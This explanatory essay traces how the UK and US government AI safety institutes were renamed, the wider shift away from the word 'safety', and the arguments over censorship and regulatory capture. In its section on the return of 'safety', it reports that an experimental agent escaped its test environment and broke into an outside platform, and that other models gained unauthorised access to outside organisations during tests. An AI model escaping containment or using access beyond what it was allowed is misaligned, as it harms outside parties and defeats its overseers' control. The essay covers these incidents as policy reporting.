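# From AI safety to AI security and standards: the renaming of government institutes and the dispute over its effects

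## How the British and American AI safety institutes got their new names

In November 2023 the British and American governments each founded an AI Safety Institute, a team of government scientists who would study what the most capable AI models can do and what harm could result. Both teams still exist under new names. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, renamed the British one the AI Security Institute. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, announced that the American one would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both new names leave out "safety", and people who work on AI policy have disagreed ever since about how much else the institutes dropped.

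Officials in both countries used the abbreviation AISI before the change, so "the UK institute" and "the US centre" are clearer names. Both mainly evaluate AI models. Staff run structured tests on a model before or after its release. They might ask it the questions that someone building a chemical weapon would need answered, or set it to work on a practice computer network to see whether it can break in. They concentrate on frontier AI, the field's term for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which only a handful of companies make.

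### Two bodies without legal powers

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the UK institute on 26 October 2023, and his government published the institute's founding paper on 2 November, the last day of the first AI Safety Summit. Michelle Donelan (2023) gave both dates to a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* presented the institute as the permanent form of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research group the government had assembled earlier that year.

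Ministers justified the institute in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) by arguing that companies ran most tests of frontier AI themselves, with no common standard, and that nobody outside could verify the results. They added that some tests need very sensitive knowledge that only a state holds, so national security was part of the case for the institute from the start. The institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the prime minister broke up the department and, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, moved the institute to the Cabinet Office.

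Gina Raimondo, commerce secretary under President Biden, announced the American institute on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed an executive order on AI. She placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Her department wanted the institute to help write standards for the safety, security and testing of models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and to give researchers a place to test for new risks. Standards were therefore part of the institute's work well before Lutnick added the word to its name.

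Lutnick left the centre inside NIST, as the agency's acting director, Craig Burkhardt, told its advisory committee a week later (*NIST Announcements*, 2025). The centre has since changed its name again. NIST's page, now called *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, opens with the same words as Lutnick's list of tasks, but with "SI" in place of "AI". In October 2026 the centre was still a Commerce Department unit, although CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials.

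Neither body can make a company hand over a model. The UK government wrote in the founding paper that the institute "is not a regulator", would take no responsibility for release decisions and would not declare any system safe. The leading companies had pledged to give the Taskforce priority access to their systems, and ministers meant to ask them to do the same for the institute. Three years later the government still relied on requests. At the end of November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned of AI systems that might build their own successors without human control, but 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* contains only a request that companies be transparent and an offer of the institute's help with independent evaluation.

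The American position is much the same. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump told agencies to design a framework under which developers may give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. On 10 November 2026, two members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill that would make reviews compulsory, but developers would have to give access to their models to the National Security Agency, the government's signals-intelligence and code-making service, rather than to the US centre. The centre also had no statute of its own in the summer of 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill to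 establish it in law, which had just cleared committee.

A regulator can issue fines whatever it is called, but these two institutes depend on companies agreeing to show them models and on ministers or legislators deciding that their work deserves funding. The name is part of how each institute asks for access and funding, which is one reason officials changed it and others objected.

### What the two words cover

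People use "AI safety" in a broad and a narrow sense. In the British institute's founding paper of 2023, the UK government used the broad sense, defining AI safety as the understanding, prevention and mitigation of harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, and whether physical, psychological, social or economic. That definition covers almost anything that goes wrong with AI. Many researchers use the term much more narrowly, for work on systems that do not do what their makers intend. The extreme case is loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' wishes and they can neither stop nor correct it.

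"AI security" has three quite different senses. Engineers usually mean protecting AI systems from attack, for instance by preventing the theft of a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that make up the model). Police officers and weapons experts mean protecting people from misuse, the field's term for someone using AI against them. Ministers may mean the interests of the state, which can extend to a lead over rival countries or independence from their technology.

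| Harm | "Safety", broad sense | "Safety", narrow sense | "Security" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Yes | Seldom | No |
| Misuse for biological weapons | Yes | No | Yes, as hostile use |
| Cyberattack | Yes | No | Yes, whether the AI system is the target or the tool |
| Accidents | Yes | Yes, if the system departs from what its makers intended | Usually no |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Unsettled: there need be no attacker, but a state can treat it as a threat |

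Some of these cells are arguable. People who use "safety" in the narrow sense rarely have bias in mind, though one could argue that a biased system fails to do what its makers intend and so belongs under safety even in that sense. The bottom right cell causes trouble later because whether "security" includes loss of control depends on who is using the word.

The founding paper also defines AI security, in the engineering sense of protecting models, and systems that contain them, from attack, theft and leaks. Under that definition, an "AI Security Institute" would spend its time guarding model weights. Kyle clearly meant something else in 2025, and his government had no agreed written definition that matched his meaning.

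### Security work before the new names

Much of the renamed bodies' work began before the renaming. In a 2023 paper, the UK government listed four areas for the institute's early evaluations. "Dual-use capabilities" covered a model's ability to help with cybercrime, biological and chemical science, disinformation campaigns and acquiring weapons. "System safety and security" covered the safeguards that companies build into models to stop dangerous answers, and how easily a determined person could get past them. The third area was societal impacts, including biased outputs and discrimination. The fourth was loss of control, where testers would look for models' ability to deceive operators, replicate without help or adapt when humans try to intervene. The government also committed the institute to drawing on experts from defence and national security.

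The institute's published results soon showed a similar focus on security. In May 2024, nine months before its name changed, the institute reported on five unnamed large language models. Several of them answered expert-written questions in chemistry and biology about as well as people with doctorates. They solved cyber exercises designed for secondary-school pupils but struggled with ones for university students, and simple tricks got past the safeguards of all five. This is a small sample of the institute's work, but most of it concerns biology, chemistry, hacking and safeguards.

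On 24 October 2024, President Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI that made the American institute the government's primary point of contact with private AI developers for voluntary testing. The institute was to lead unclassified tests of frontier models before release, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", which means what a model can do when nobody directs it. The memorandum assigned nuclear risk to the Department of Energy. It also asked that the tests cover, where appropriate, risks to civil rights and liberties, such as discrimination and bias.

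Four weeks later, on 20 November, the institute set up an interagency taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). The institute chaired the taskforce, whose members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and from the National Institutes of Health. Its fields included nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. In the same month the American and British institutes published a joint test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering biology, hacking, software development and safeguards. The guidelines that the American institute circulated for comment in 2024, and again in January 2025, dealt with the misuse of powerful models. This output was largely about security, although the word was not in the institute's name.

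The renamings were still more than cosmetic. In 2024 both institutes had wide mandates but programmes focused heavily on security. Kyle and Lutnick each had to decide what to do with the rest of the mandate, and they made different choices.

### Kyle's announcement

Kyle announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, a few days after an international AI summit in Paris. He or his department explained it in a press release and a speech on 14 February, and in a letter to the Commons science committee and a written statement to Parliament on 24 February. The four texts share many sentences but differ slightly.

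The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name would reflect a focus on serious risks "with security implications", including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also argued that a revitalised institute would raise public confidence in AI, so more people and firms would use it and the economy would grow. Kyle's (2025) letter to the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, added that the change brought the body "into line with public expectations". On camera, in a report by Brooksl, he said he wanted to be honest with the public about the work the institute was actually doing.

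The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle explained that its staff are scientists, not politicians, and should not be deciding what counts as bias or discrimination. In the letter, he said his department was instead handling bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems, and through its work on AI assurance, meaning methods for checking that a system is fit to use.

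Of the two subjects Kyle excluded, only bias had been in the institute's remit, as one of the things its societal evaluations would examine. The founding paper's account of the institute's work includes disinformation but not freedom of speech, so in excluding it Kyle was mostly ruling out something that nobody had assigned to the institute. The most likely explanation is that he had critics of "censorship" in mind, at home or in Washington, though he did not say so.

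The announcement also created a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on crime that AI makes easier, starting with images of child sexual abuse. The institute would assess frontier AI with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence. It would also work with the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security. Kyle told it to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", meaning whether or not the public can download them. He said in Munich that Britain would share the results with allies but could not discuss them publicly. The press release also announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, on using AI in public services.

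Kyle promised in the press release that the work "won't change", but in the same sentence he spoke of a "renewed focus". In his written statement, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) went further and told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, who had chaired the institute since its founding, also said in the press release that the focus had been on security from the start.

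This describes where most of the effort went fairly well, given the results of May 2024, but it is wrong about the mandate. eWeek compared the 2025 wording with the goal announced at the launch, which was to explore all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely, and called the change a significant departure. The 2023 paper supports that judgment, since it gave societal impacts equal standing with dual-use capabilities, loss of control and safeguards. Kyle could therefore truthfully tell the biologists and hackers on the staff that their work was safe, but he could not have told that to anyone the institute had hired to measure discrimination.

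The four texts differ on loss of control. The press release omits it and lists only dangers from people who misuse AI. Kyle devoted a passage of his speech to it, telling the conference that the institute's scientists want to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems "would be catastrophic". The letter and the written statement both cite the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for the warning that risks may come "from the models themselves". These three texts show that the institute had not given up the subject, and that Kyle's use of "security" covered the bottom right cell of the table. A journalist who worked from the press release alone would have concluded that the institute had given the subject up.

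In October 2026, the AI Security Institute's website still gave its goal as making advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial". The mission statement on the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page, which is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, mentions neither safety nor security.

### Lutnick's statement

Lutnick announced a break with the past, whereas Kyle told Parliament that little was changing. The headline of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls the new body "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science", implying that the old one was neither. Lutnick complained that for too long "censorship and regulations" had operated "under the guise of national security", and he promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. He gave no example of a rule or an act of censorship by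 the institute, which had no power to make rules.

The rest of the statement lists the centre's tasks in milder language. The centre is to be "industry's primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing and joint research on commercial AI, which gives companies one office to call if they want the government to examine a model or want to know what concerns government testers. It is also to sign voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, help industry write voluntary standards, and coordinate with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies.

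The centre will focus those evaluations on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The U.S. Department of Commerce did not define "demonstrable". The word most obviously means that a tester should be able to show the danger in an experiment, for example by getting a model to give correct instructions for making a toxin, and that the centre should not speculate about future systems. Taken literally, it does not exclude loss of control. The British founding paper listed deception of operators and self-replication as things to test for, and a laboratory can demonstrate either if a model is capable of it. The examples narrow the phrase, because all three concern people who use AI to do harm.

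The centre's tasks on foreign models are more specific than anything in Kyle's texts. The department told it to evaluate the capabilities of "U.S. and adversary AI systems", how widely foreign systems are spreading, and the state of international competition in AI. The centre is also to look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden triggers that change a system's normal behaviour) and other covert malicious behaviour. Researchers on safety in the narrow sense also look for covert behaviour in models, whoever built them. The department assigned that search only for adversaries' systems, although its introduction mentions finding threats in systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad".

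The last task on the list is the strangest for a testing body, because it is a trade negotiator's job. The centre is to represent American interests abroad, guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and, with another NIST laboratory, secure American dominance of international AI standards. A laboratory that must report honestly on what American models can do wrong now also has to argue to foreign governments against rules for those models. It may manage both, but foreign regulators have a new reason to discount its findings.

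### Comparing the two texts

The British and American texts differ less than the new names, which suggest that Britain chose security and America chose commerce. Although the American name omits "security", the American text uses the word throughout, in all three senses: the security of AI systems, protection against biological and chemical weapons, and the standing of the United States against its rivals. Both governments want to test for chemical, biological and cyber capabilities, involve defence agencies, and examine models from any country. Both also took care to reassure industry. Kyle insisted in Munich that testing was no barrier to market access.

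Lutnick kept much of the institute's existing role, although he described the change as a break. His statement makes the centre the "primary point of contact" and has it lead voluntary, unclassified testing, as Biden's memorandum had done just over seven months earlier. It gives the same examples of risk in the same order (cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons) but omits the memorandum's fourth, system autonomy. It also drops the reference to civil rights and bias, and "safety" appears only in the institute's old name. Because the list is introduced with "such as", the centre may still study autonomy, but Lutnick did not ask it to.

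Both governments dropped bias as a concern, but they differed over loss of control. Kyle used "security" broadly enough to include it, though it is a danger with no human enemy behind it, while Lutnick used the word at least as often but only for threats from enemies. Staff at the two institutes may or may not have followed these statements, since an instruction in a press statement binds a laboratory only as far as its directors, budgets and company agreements allow.

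The word "security" in the British name still implies a danger that the public needs protection from, which is why Kyle could say that the name matched what people expected of such an institute. The phrase "standards and innovation" in the American name describes products, and does not indicate that the office checks whether a chatbot will help someone make a nerve agent.

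## The wider move away from the word "safety", and its partial return

Officials had left "safety" out of a name before Kyle and Lutnick did. Sunak's government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain and South Korea co-hosted the follow-up six months later and called it the AI Seoul Summit. Biden was still president and Sunak still prime minister, so the politicians who renamed the institutes in 2025 played no part in the omission. It may not mean much, since many summits are named after cities.

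| Date | Name | Is "safety" in it? |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | Yes |
| May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | No |
| November 2024 | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | Yes |
| February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | No |
| February 2025 | AI Security Institute (UK) | No |
| June 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US) | No |
| December 2025 | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | No |
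| February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | No |
| February 2026 | International AI Safety Report, second edition | Yes |
| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | No, though the text uses it |
| November 2026 | House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus | Yes |

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often "safety" and "security" appear in parliamentary debates, congressional records or policy papers on AI, so the evidence for the trend consists of examples like these. Names are also somewhat unusual examples, because officials choose them to attract notice, and a name can change while the documents keep the old vocabulary. A proper count would have to distinguish "AI safety" from "online safety", and "AI security" from "national security", or it would mostly count uses from other debates.

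Safety was the subject of the first AI summit. Later summits dropped the word from their titles but kept safety on their agendas as one item among several. In Seoul, governments issued a declaration on "safe, innovative and inclusive AI" and a separate statement on cooperation in "AI Safety Science". Trust in AI was one of five themes the French organisers set for the Paris summit, where JD Vance, the American vice president, told delegates he had not come to talk about AI safety. For the New Delhi summit, the Indian government had seven working groups, including one on "Safe and Trusted AI".

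A different government or pair of governments chose each summit's title, so the titles could differ without any coordinated retreat from the word "safety". India, for instance, has none of the leading frontier AI companies, so its government would presumably have been less interested in a summit about testing those companies' models than in one about what AI could do for the country.

### The international network

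The network of institutes is a clearer example than the summits because the same members used both names. Institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Union founded it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The word "safety" appears five times in the first paragraph of the mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), and the founders wanted the network to start "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety".

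Thirteen months later, the members dropped "safety" from the name of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, dated 9 December 2025, gives the new name as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members had confirmed the change at a meeting in San Diego the week before. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) dates the UK institute's own statement to 8 December. The network had the same ten members as at its founding, including the United States, and Britain became its coordinator.

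The British government attributed the name change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Neither really explains why "safety" was dropped, since the members could have measured fast-moving models just as well under the old name. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, spoke instead of making trust "the foundation of progress", and his department linked public trust to adoption and jobs. The announcement uses "safety" only in the network's old name.

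The new name does not include "security" either. It describes a method but not the harm that the method is meant to address. This has an advantage for the ten member governments, which disagree about which dangers matter but can all support better measurement. The members have not given this as their reason for the name.

The network's later work fits the name. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the members' first joint guidance for outside evaluators, which they presented at a 2026 meeting in Seoul, held alongside a machine-learning conference. The guidance covers how to decide what a test is for, pick suitable benchmarks, keep settings and scoring comparable between laboratories, get a model to perform as well as it can (known as elicitation), and keep logs so that others can trace a result. An evaluator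 could use it to measure how well a model plans a cyberattack or how well it does a tax return. The guidance is therefore widely useful, but it cannot settle which abilities governments ought to worry about.

### Who kept the word

Several members of the network never changed their names. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, for example, still used those names when they wrote discussion papers around the Seoul meeting. Governments also continued to found bodies with "safety" in their names. India announced a safety institute about two weeks before Kyle spoke in Munich. Australia, also a member of the network, announced one in late November 2025, about two weeks before the network dropped "safety" from its name.

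The International AI Safety Report also kept its title for its second edition, although the UK's AI Security Institute provides its secretariat. Outside government, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, has kept its name and still publishes the *AI Safety Newsletter*.

The third paper at Seoul came from France's institute, INESIA. It is harder to say whether INESIA kept the word "safety", because French has one everyday word, *sécurité*, for both safety and security. Canada's institute has "Safety" in its official English name and *sécurité* in its official French one. INESIA also has *sécurité* in its name, but the UK institute translates it as "Security".

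German (*Sicherheit*), Spanish (*seguridad*) and Chinese (*anquan*) also generally use one word for both "safety" and "security". A German translator therefore gets the same word for the UK institute's old and new names, and has to add an explanation or leave them in English. Speakers of such languages can still draw the distinction. French nuclear engineers use *sûreté* for preventing accidents and *sécurité* for guarding against sabotage and theft. The Japanese government borrowed the English word "safety", spelled out in Japanese characters, for its own institute. But a politician in Berlin or Madrid cannot signal a change of policy by swapping one word for the other, as Kyle did, which is a good reason not to read much into the name of an institute outside the English-speaking countries.

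### The "super intelligence" order

In a speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026, Trump proposed that the United States replace the term "artificial intelligence" itself with "super intelligence". He argued that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", MeriTalk reported. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, used the new term at the Security Council the next day. Trump also ran a poll on Truth Social, his social network, which did not include the option of keeping the old name. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" and the rest to "superior intelligence".

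On 29 September, a week after the speech, Trump signed the executive order published as the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). In the full text, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, he argues that today's frontier systems do more than "imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence" and that the new term better captures their promise, potential and growing capabilities. The White House's accompanying *Fact Sheet* (2026) makes the same argument. The newspaper adds that the White House wants to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI. This is a plausible interpretation, but the order does not mention public opinion.

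Executive agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, public communications, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. They need not revise existing regulations, contracts, grants or earlier presidential actions, and they cannot change the wording of statutes. Trump also declared that the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms, even though its officials administer laws that contain them. According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, the order imposes no obligations on private parties and carries no penalties. The firm still suggests that companies choose their words carefully in proposals and filings to agencies.

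NIST has posted a notice that it is updating its language, and the US centre's latest name follows the order. Other offices have been slower. For example, the White House's page for the fact sheet has a menu link called "Lead the World in AI".

Trump replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" but kept the legal definition. Until he or Congress decides otherwise, "super intelligence" means what section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code calls artificial intelligence, which is machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set. That probably includes spam filters, which federal agencies would now have to call a form of super intelligence.

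This is awkward because researchers already use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task, and much of the debate about loss of control concerns such systems. *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) describes the change as an attempt to rebrand AI with "an existing term of art". *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, explains to readers that the White House meant AI in general. Federal scientists writing about the hypothetical system will need to include a similar explanation or use another term.

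The order gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to send the president draft legislation with a new definition. He has to assess whether it should modify or replace the statutory definition, and propose matching amendments to other laws. No draft appears to have become public by the start of December, but this is weak evidence that he missed the deadline, since the order does not require anyone to publish the proposal. Only Congress could put the new definition into law. If it did, a narrower or broader definition would change which products fall under every statute that relies on the present one. Arnold & Porter advise companies to watch this part of the order.

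Trump's later statements about the new term have gone much further than the order. On 8 October he posted that the White House considers people who use the old name "THE ENEMY". In late November he complained that a Fox News presenter had kept using the old name, and said that Paul Atkins, the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, would soon make the new term mandatory. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* notes that he did not explain who would have to use the new term or how Atkins would enforce it.

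The order does not contain the words "safety", "security" or "risk". Trump wrote only about capability and opportunity in it, but on the same day he signed another document that reintroduced the word "safety".

### The return of "safety"

In June 2026 the administration was still avoiding the word "safety" in its titles. Trump's order on voluntary access to frontier models was titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). In July an experimental OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. On 4 August officials met the companies to discuss government review of models before launch. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks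 private* (2026) described the talks as being about a "safety framework".

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Neither the title nor the subtitle, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", includes the word "safety", but the text does. In the long passages reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the signatories hold every company responsible for developing its technology "safely", agree to meet to "improve the safety of their systems", and call their controls critical to "a safe future for everyone".

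The accord's signatories commit to four layers of controls. Each company is to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and put an independent committee of its board in charge of oversight. The accord is voluntary, but the signatories say it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

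The details of the first layer matter more than the word itself. Companies are to watch for dangers in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, as in Lutnick's list. They are also to monitor the "alignment" of their models, safety researchers' term for whether a system pursues what its makers intend, and to make sure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Unlike Lutnick's examples, this last clause is about damage a system does with nobody directing it, which is safety in the narrow sense. The events of July probably explain why the signatories wanted it.

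It is unclear who drafted the accord, so the word "safety" may have come more from the companies than from the administration. Trump still signed the accord, nearly sixteen months after his commerce secretary announced a new name for the US centre that left out "safety".

Journalists gave the word "safety" more prominence than the signatories had. Mascellino (2026) used it in the headline *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* describes the commitments as voluntary safety standards. Trump preferred other terms, calling the standards "morally binding" and praising the companies' "self-policing". On 4 October he set up the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and said its purpose was for America to continue to lead the world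 in the technology.

Neither institute got "safety" back in its name. In October, a headline from the broadcaster CNA called the US centre an "AI testing agency", a clearer description than any of its official names. Most researchers would call the danger Burnham warned of in November a safety problem, but the British institute whose help he offered still had "Security" in its name.

The word "safety" did return in the name of a new group in Congress, the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Three House members, the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, launched it on 19 November 2026. A caucus is an informal group of members that cannot pass bills or summon witnesses. According to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026), this one will endorse and draft bills,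 arrange briefings for members after serious incidents, and connect their offices with outside experts. It also plans to use public statements and opinion articles to make "AI safety a national priority".

In *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, Smalley (2026) counted seven Republicans among the caucus's 26 founding members and found that notable given the White House's opposition to regulating AI. Including the co-chairs, eight of the 29 members are Republicans. The caucus is therefore bipartisan, though it is a small part of the 435-member House.

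The founders use "safety" for roughly what Kyle called "security". Their announcement lists catastrophic misuse, loss of control over advanced systems and threats to national security, but does not mention bias or discrimination. They have revived the word without the broad definition it had in 2023. Smalley uses the two terms interchangeably, reporting a plan to respond to "AI security incidents" where the founders promise briefings on "AI safety incidents". The caucus's name also includes "innovation", which Lutnick had added to the US centre's name, although Beyer shortened it to "the AI Safety Caucus" in his own statement.

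Democrats had won both houses of Congress two weeks before the launch, so the founders may soon have more chance of passing a bill, though agreeing on one will take longer. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Lori Trahan, a Democratic founding member, was rewriting a bill that would expand the reporting of AI safety incidents. Her co-author Jay Obernolte, a Republican founding member, had not yet accepted her changes, and she was prepared to go ahead without him.

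## The case for dropping or translating "safety"

Some people wanted officials to drop the word "safety" because they distrusted the work done under that name and hoped a new one would change the work. Others valued the work and hoped to keep it unchanged, and they thought it would last longer under another name. Both groups could accept a renamed institute.

JD Vance made the best-known attack on the word in Paris on 11 February 2025, three days before Kyle renamed the UK institute, when he said the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". He made four main points in the speech, transcribed in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He said that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, that American systems had to be free of ideological bias and must not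 become tools of censorship, and that AI would make workers more productive without replacing them.

American business groups and free-market thinkers approved of Vance's speech. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praises it as a rejection of cautious European regulation that limits expression. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, welcomed a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as "inherently a safety issue".

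Vance was willing to discuss the dangers of AI when they came from hostile governments. Near the end of his speech, he promised to protect American AI and chips from "theft and misuse" and to keep adversaries from getting AI capabilities "that threaten all of our people". But he objected to the politics he associated with "safety", as did Lutnick and David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House adviser on AI. Between them, they made three charges: that the word had become a cover for controlling speech, that large companies used it to get rules their rivals could not meet, and that the fears behind it were speculative.

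### The censorship charge

The word "safety" was already political before governments founded AI safety institutes. Social media companies call their moderation departments "Trust & Safety". In a post reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), Sacks warned of a "marriage of corporate and state power" in which trust and safety work "gets weaponized into government censorship and control". His example was the Twitter Files, internal documents about moderation that Elon Musk gave to journalists after buying Twitter. In a podcast interview quoted in DeSoto's *Trump Tech Czar Says AI's Danger More Like Orwell's '1984' Than 'Terminator'*, Sacks later called the danger "Orwellian AI", meaning systems that lie to users and rewrite history to suit the people in power.

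As evidence, Vance cited image generators that had shown George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. He supported governments stopping a predator from reaching a child online, but objected when they stopped an adult from reading an opinion that officials consider misinformation.

The institutes' documents gave this worry some basis. The British remit of 2023 included social harms, disinformation and bias. Anyone who scores a model on disinformation has to decide which statements are false, and on a disputed question that is a political decision. The stakes are higher with chatbots than with content moderation. People usually notice when a moderator deletes something they wrote, but a chatbot's maker can shape an answer before anyone reads it, and the reader has no way of knowing what is missing.

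But neither institute could order a company to change its model's answers, and their published work was mostly on other subjects. The pictures Vance cited came from commercial products. A government worried about speech could have removed opinion and bias from its institute's remit and kept the word "safety". It would also have needed something like a safety institute to find "Orwellian AI", because testing whether a model deceives its users or serves an undisclosed cause is a large part of what safety researchers do.

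A Substack essay, *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, replies more harshly, accusing the Trump administration and tech interests of conflating safety with "wokeness" so that they could dismiss widely held fears about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. The essay concedes that racial and gender bias were major targets of early safety work on language models, which made the conflation easier. This seems to me to explain why the charge of wokeness stuck, though it does little to show whether the charge was fair to the institutes.

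Lutnick's wording also weakens his side's case. He complained of censorship "under the guise of national security", then gave the US centre a list of national security tasks. If officials can hide censorship behind "safety", they can also hide it behind "security", probably more easily, since security agencies publish less.

### The regulatory capture charge

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Vance told the Paris audience that the people demanding AI rules most aggressively were very often those who already led the market. On 14 October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

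The argument depends only on fixed costs, so it works even if everyone at Anthropic is sincere. Suppose that a compulsory test cost $5 million per model. Anthropic's annual revenue was running at about $65 billion in the summer of 2026, so the test would cost it less than a hundredth of one per cent of its revenue. A start-up with revenue of $10 million would have to spend half its revenue on the same test. Vance's own example was the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. He said that small firms either pay endless legal costs or risk huge fines, and that some have blocked European users.

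Sacks made a broader version of the argument in August 2026, after leaving his White House post. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he compared an AI regulator to the DMV, the state offices that license American drivers. He argued that models would have to wait for approval while China would not face the same constraints. He also wrote that frontier AI was "too powerful to centralize", and repeated his charge that Anthropic wanted rules that only it could easily meet, at the expense of start-ups and open-source models.

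Anthropic's first responses were partly about its politics. Co-founder Jack Clark, whose post had prompted the accusation, called it "perplexing" and said that the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Chief executive Dario Amodei aligned himself with Vance, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Amodei also addressed the harm to start-ups, pointing out that California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

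He wrote more generally in August 2026 that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow frontier companies down and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt firms below a certain revenue or training spend, or apply only to the most advanced models. Under such an exemption, the start-up in the example pays nothing. Sacks is still partly right, because a company that grows past the threshold loses the exemption and has to compete with rivals who can spread the cost over far more customers.

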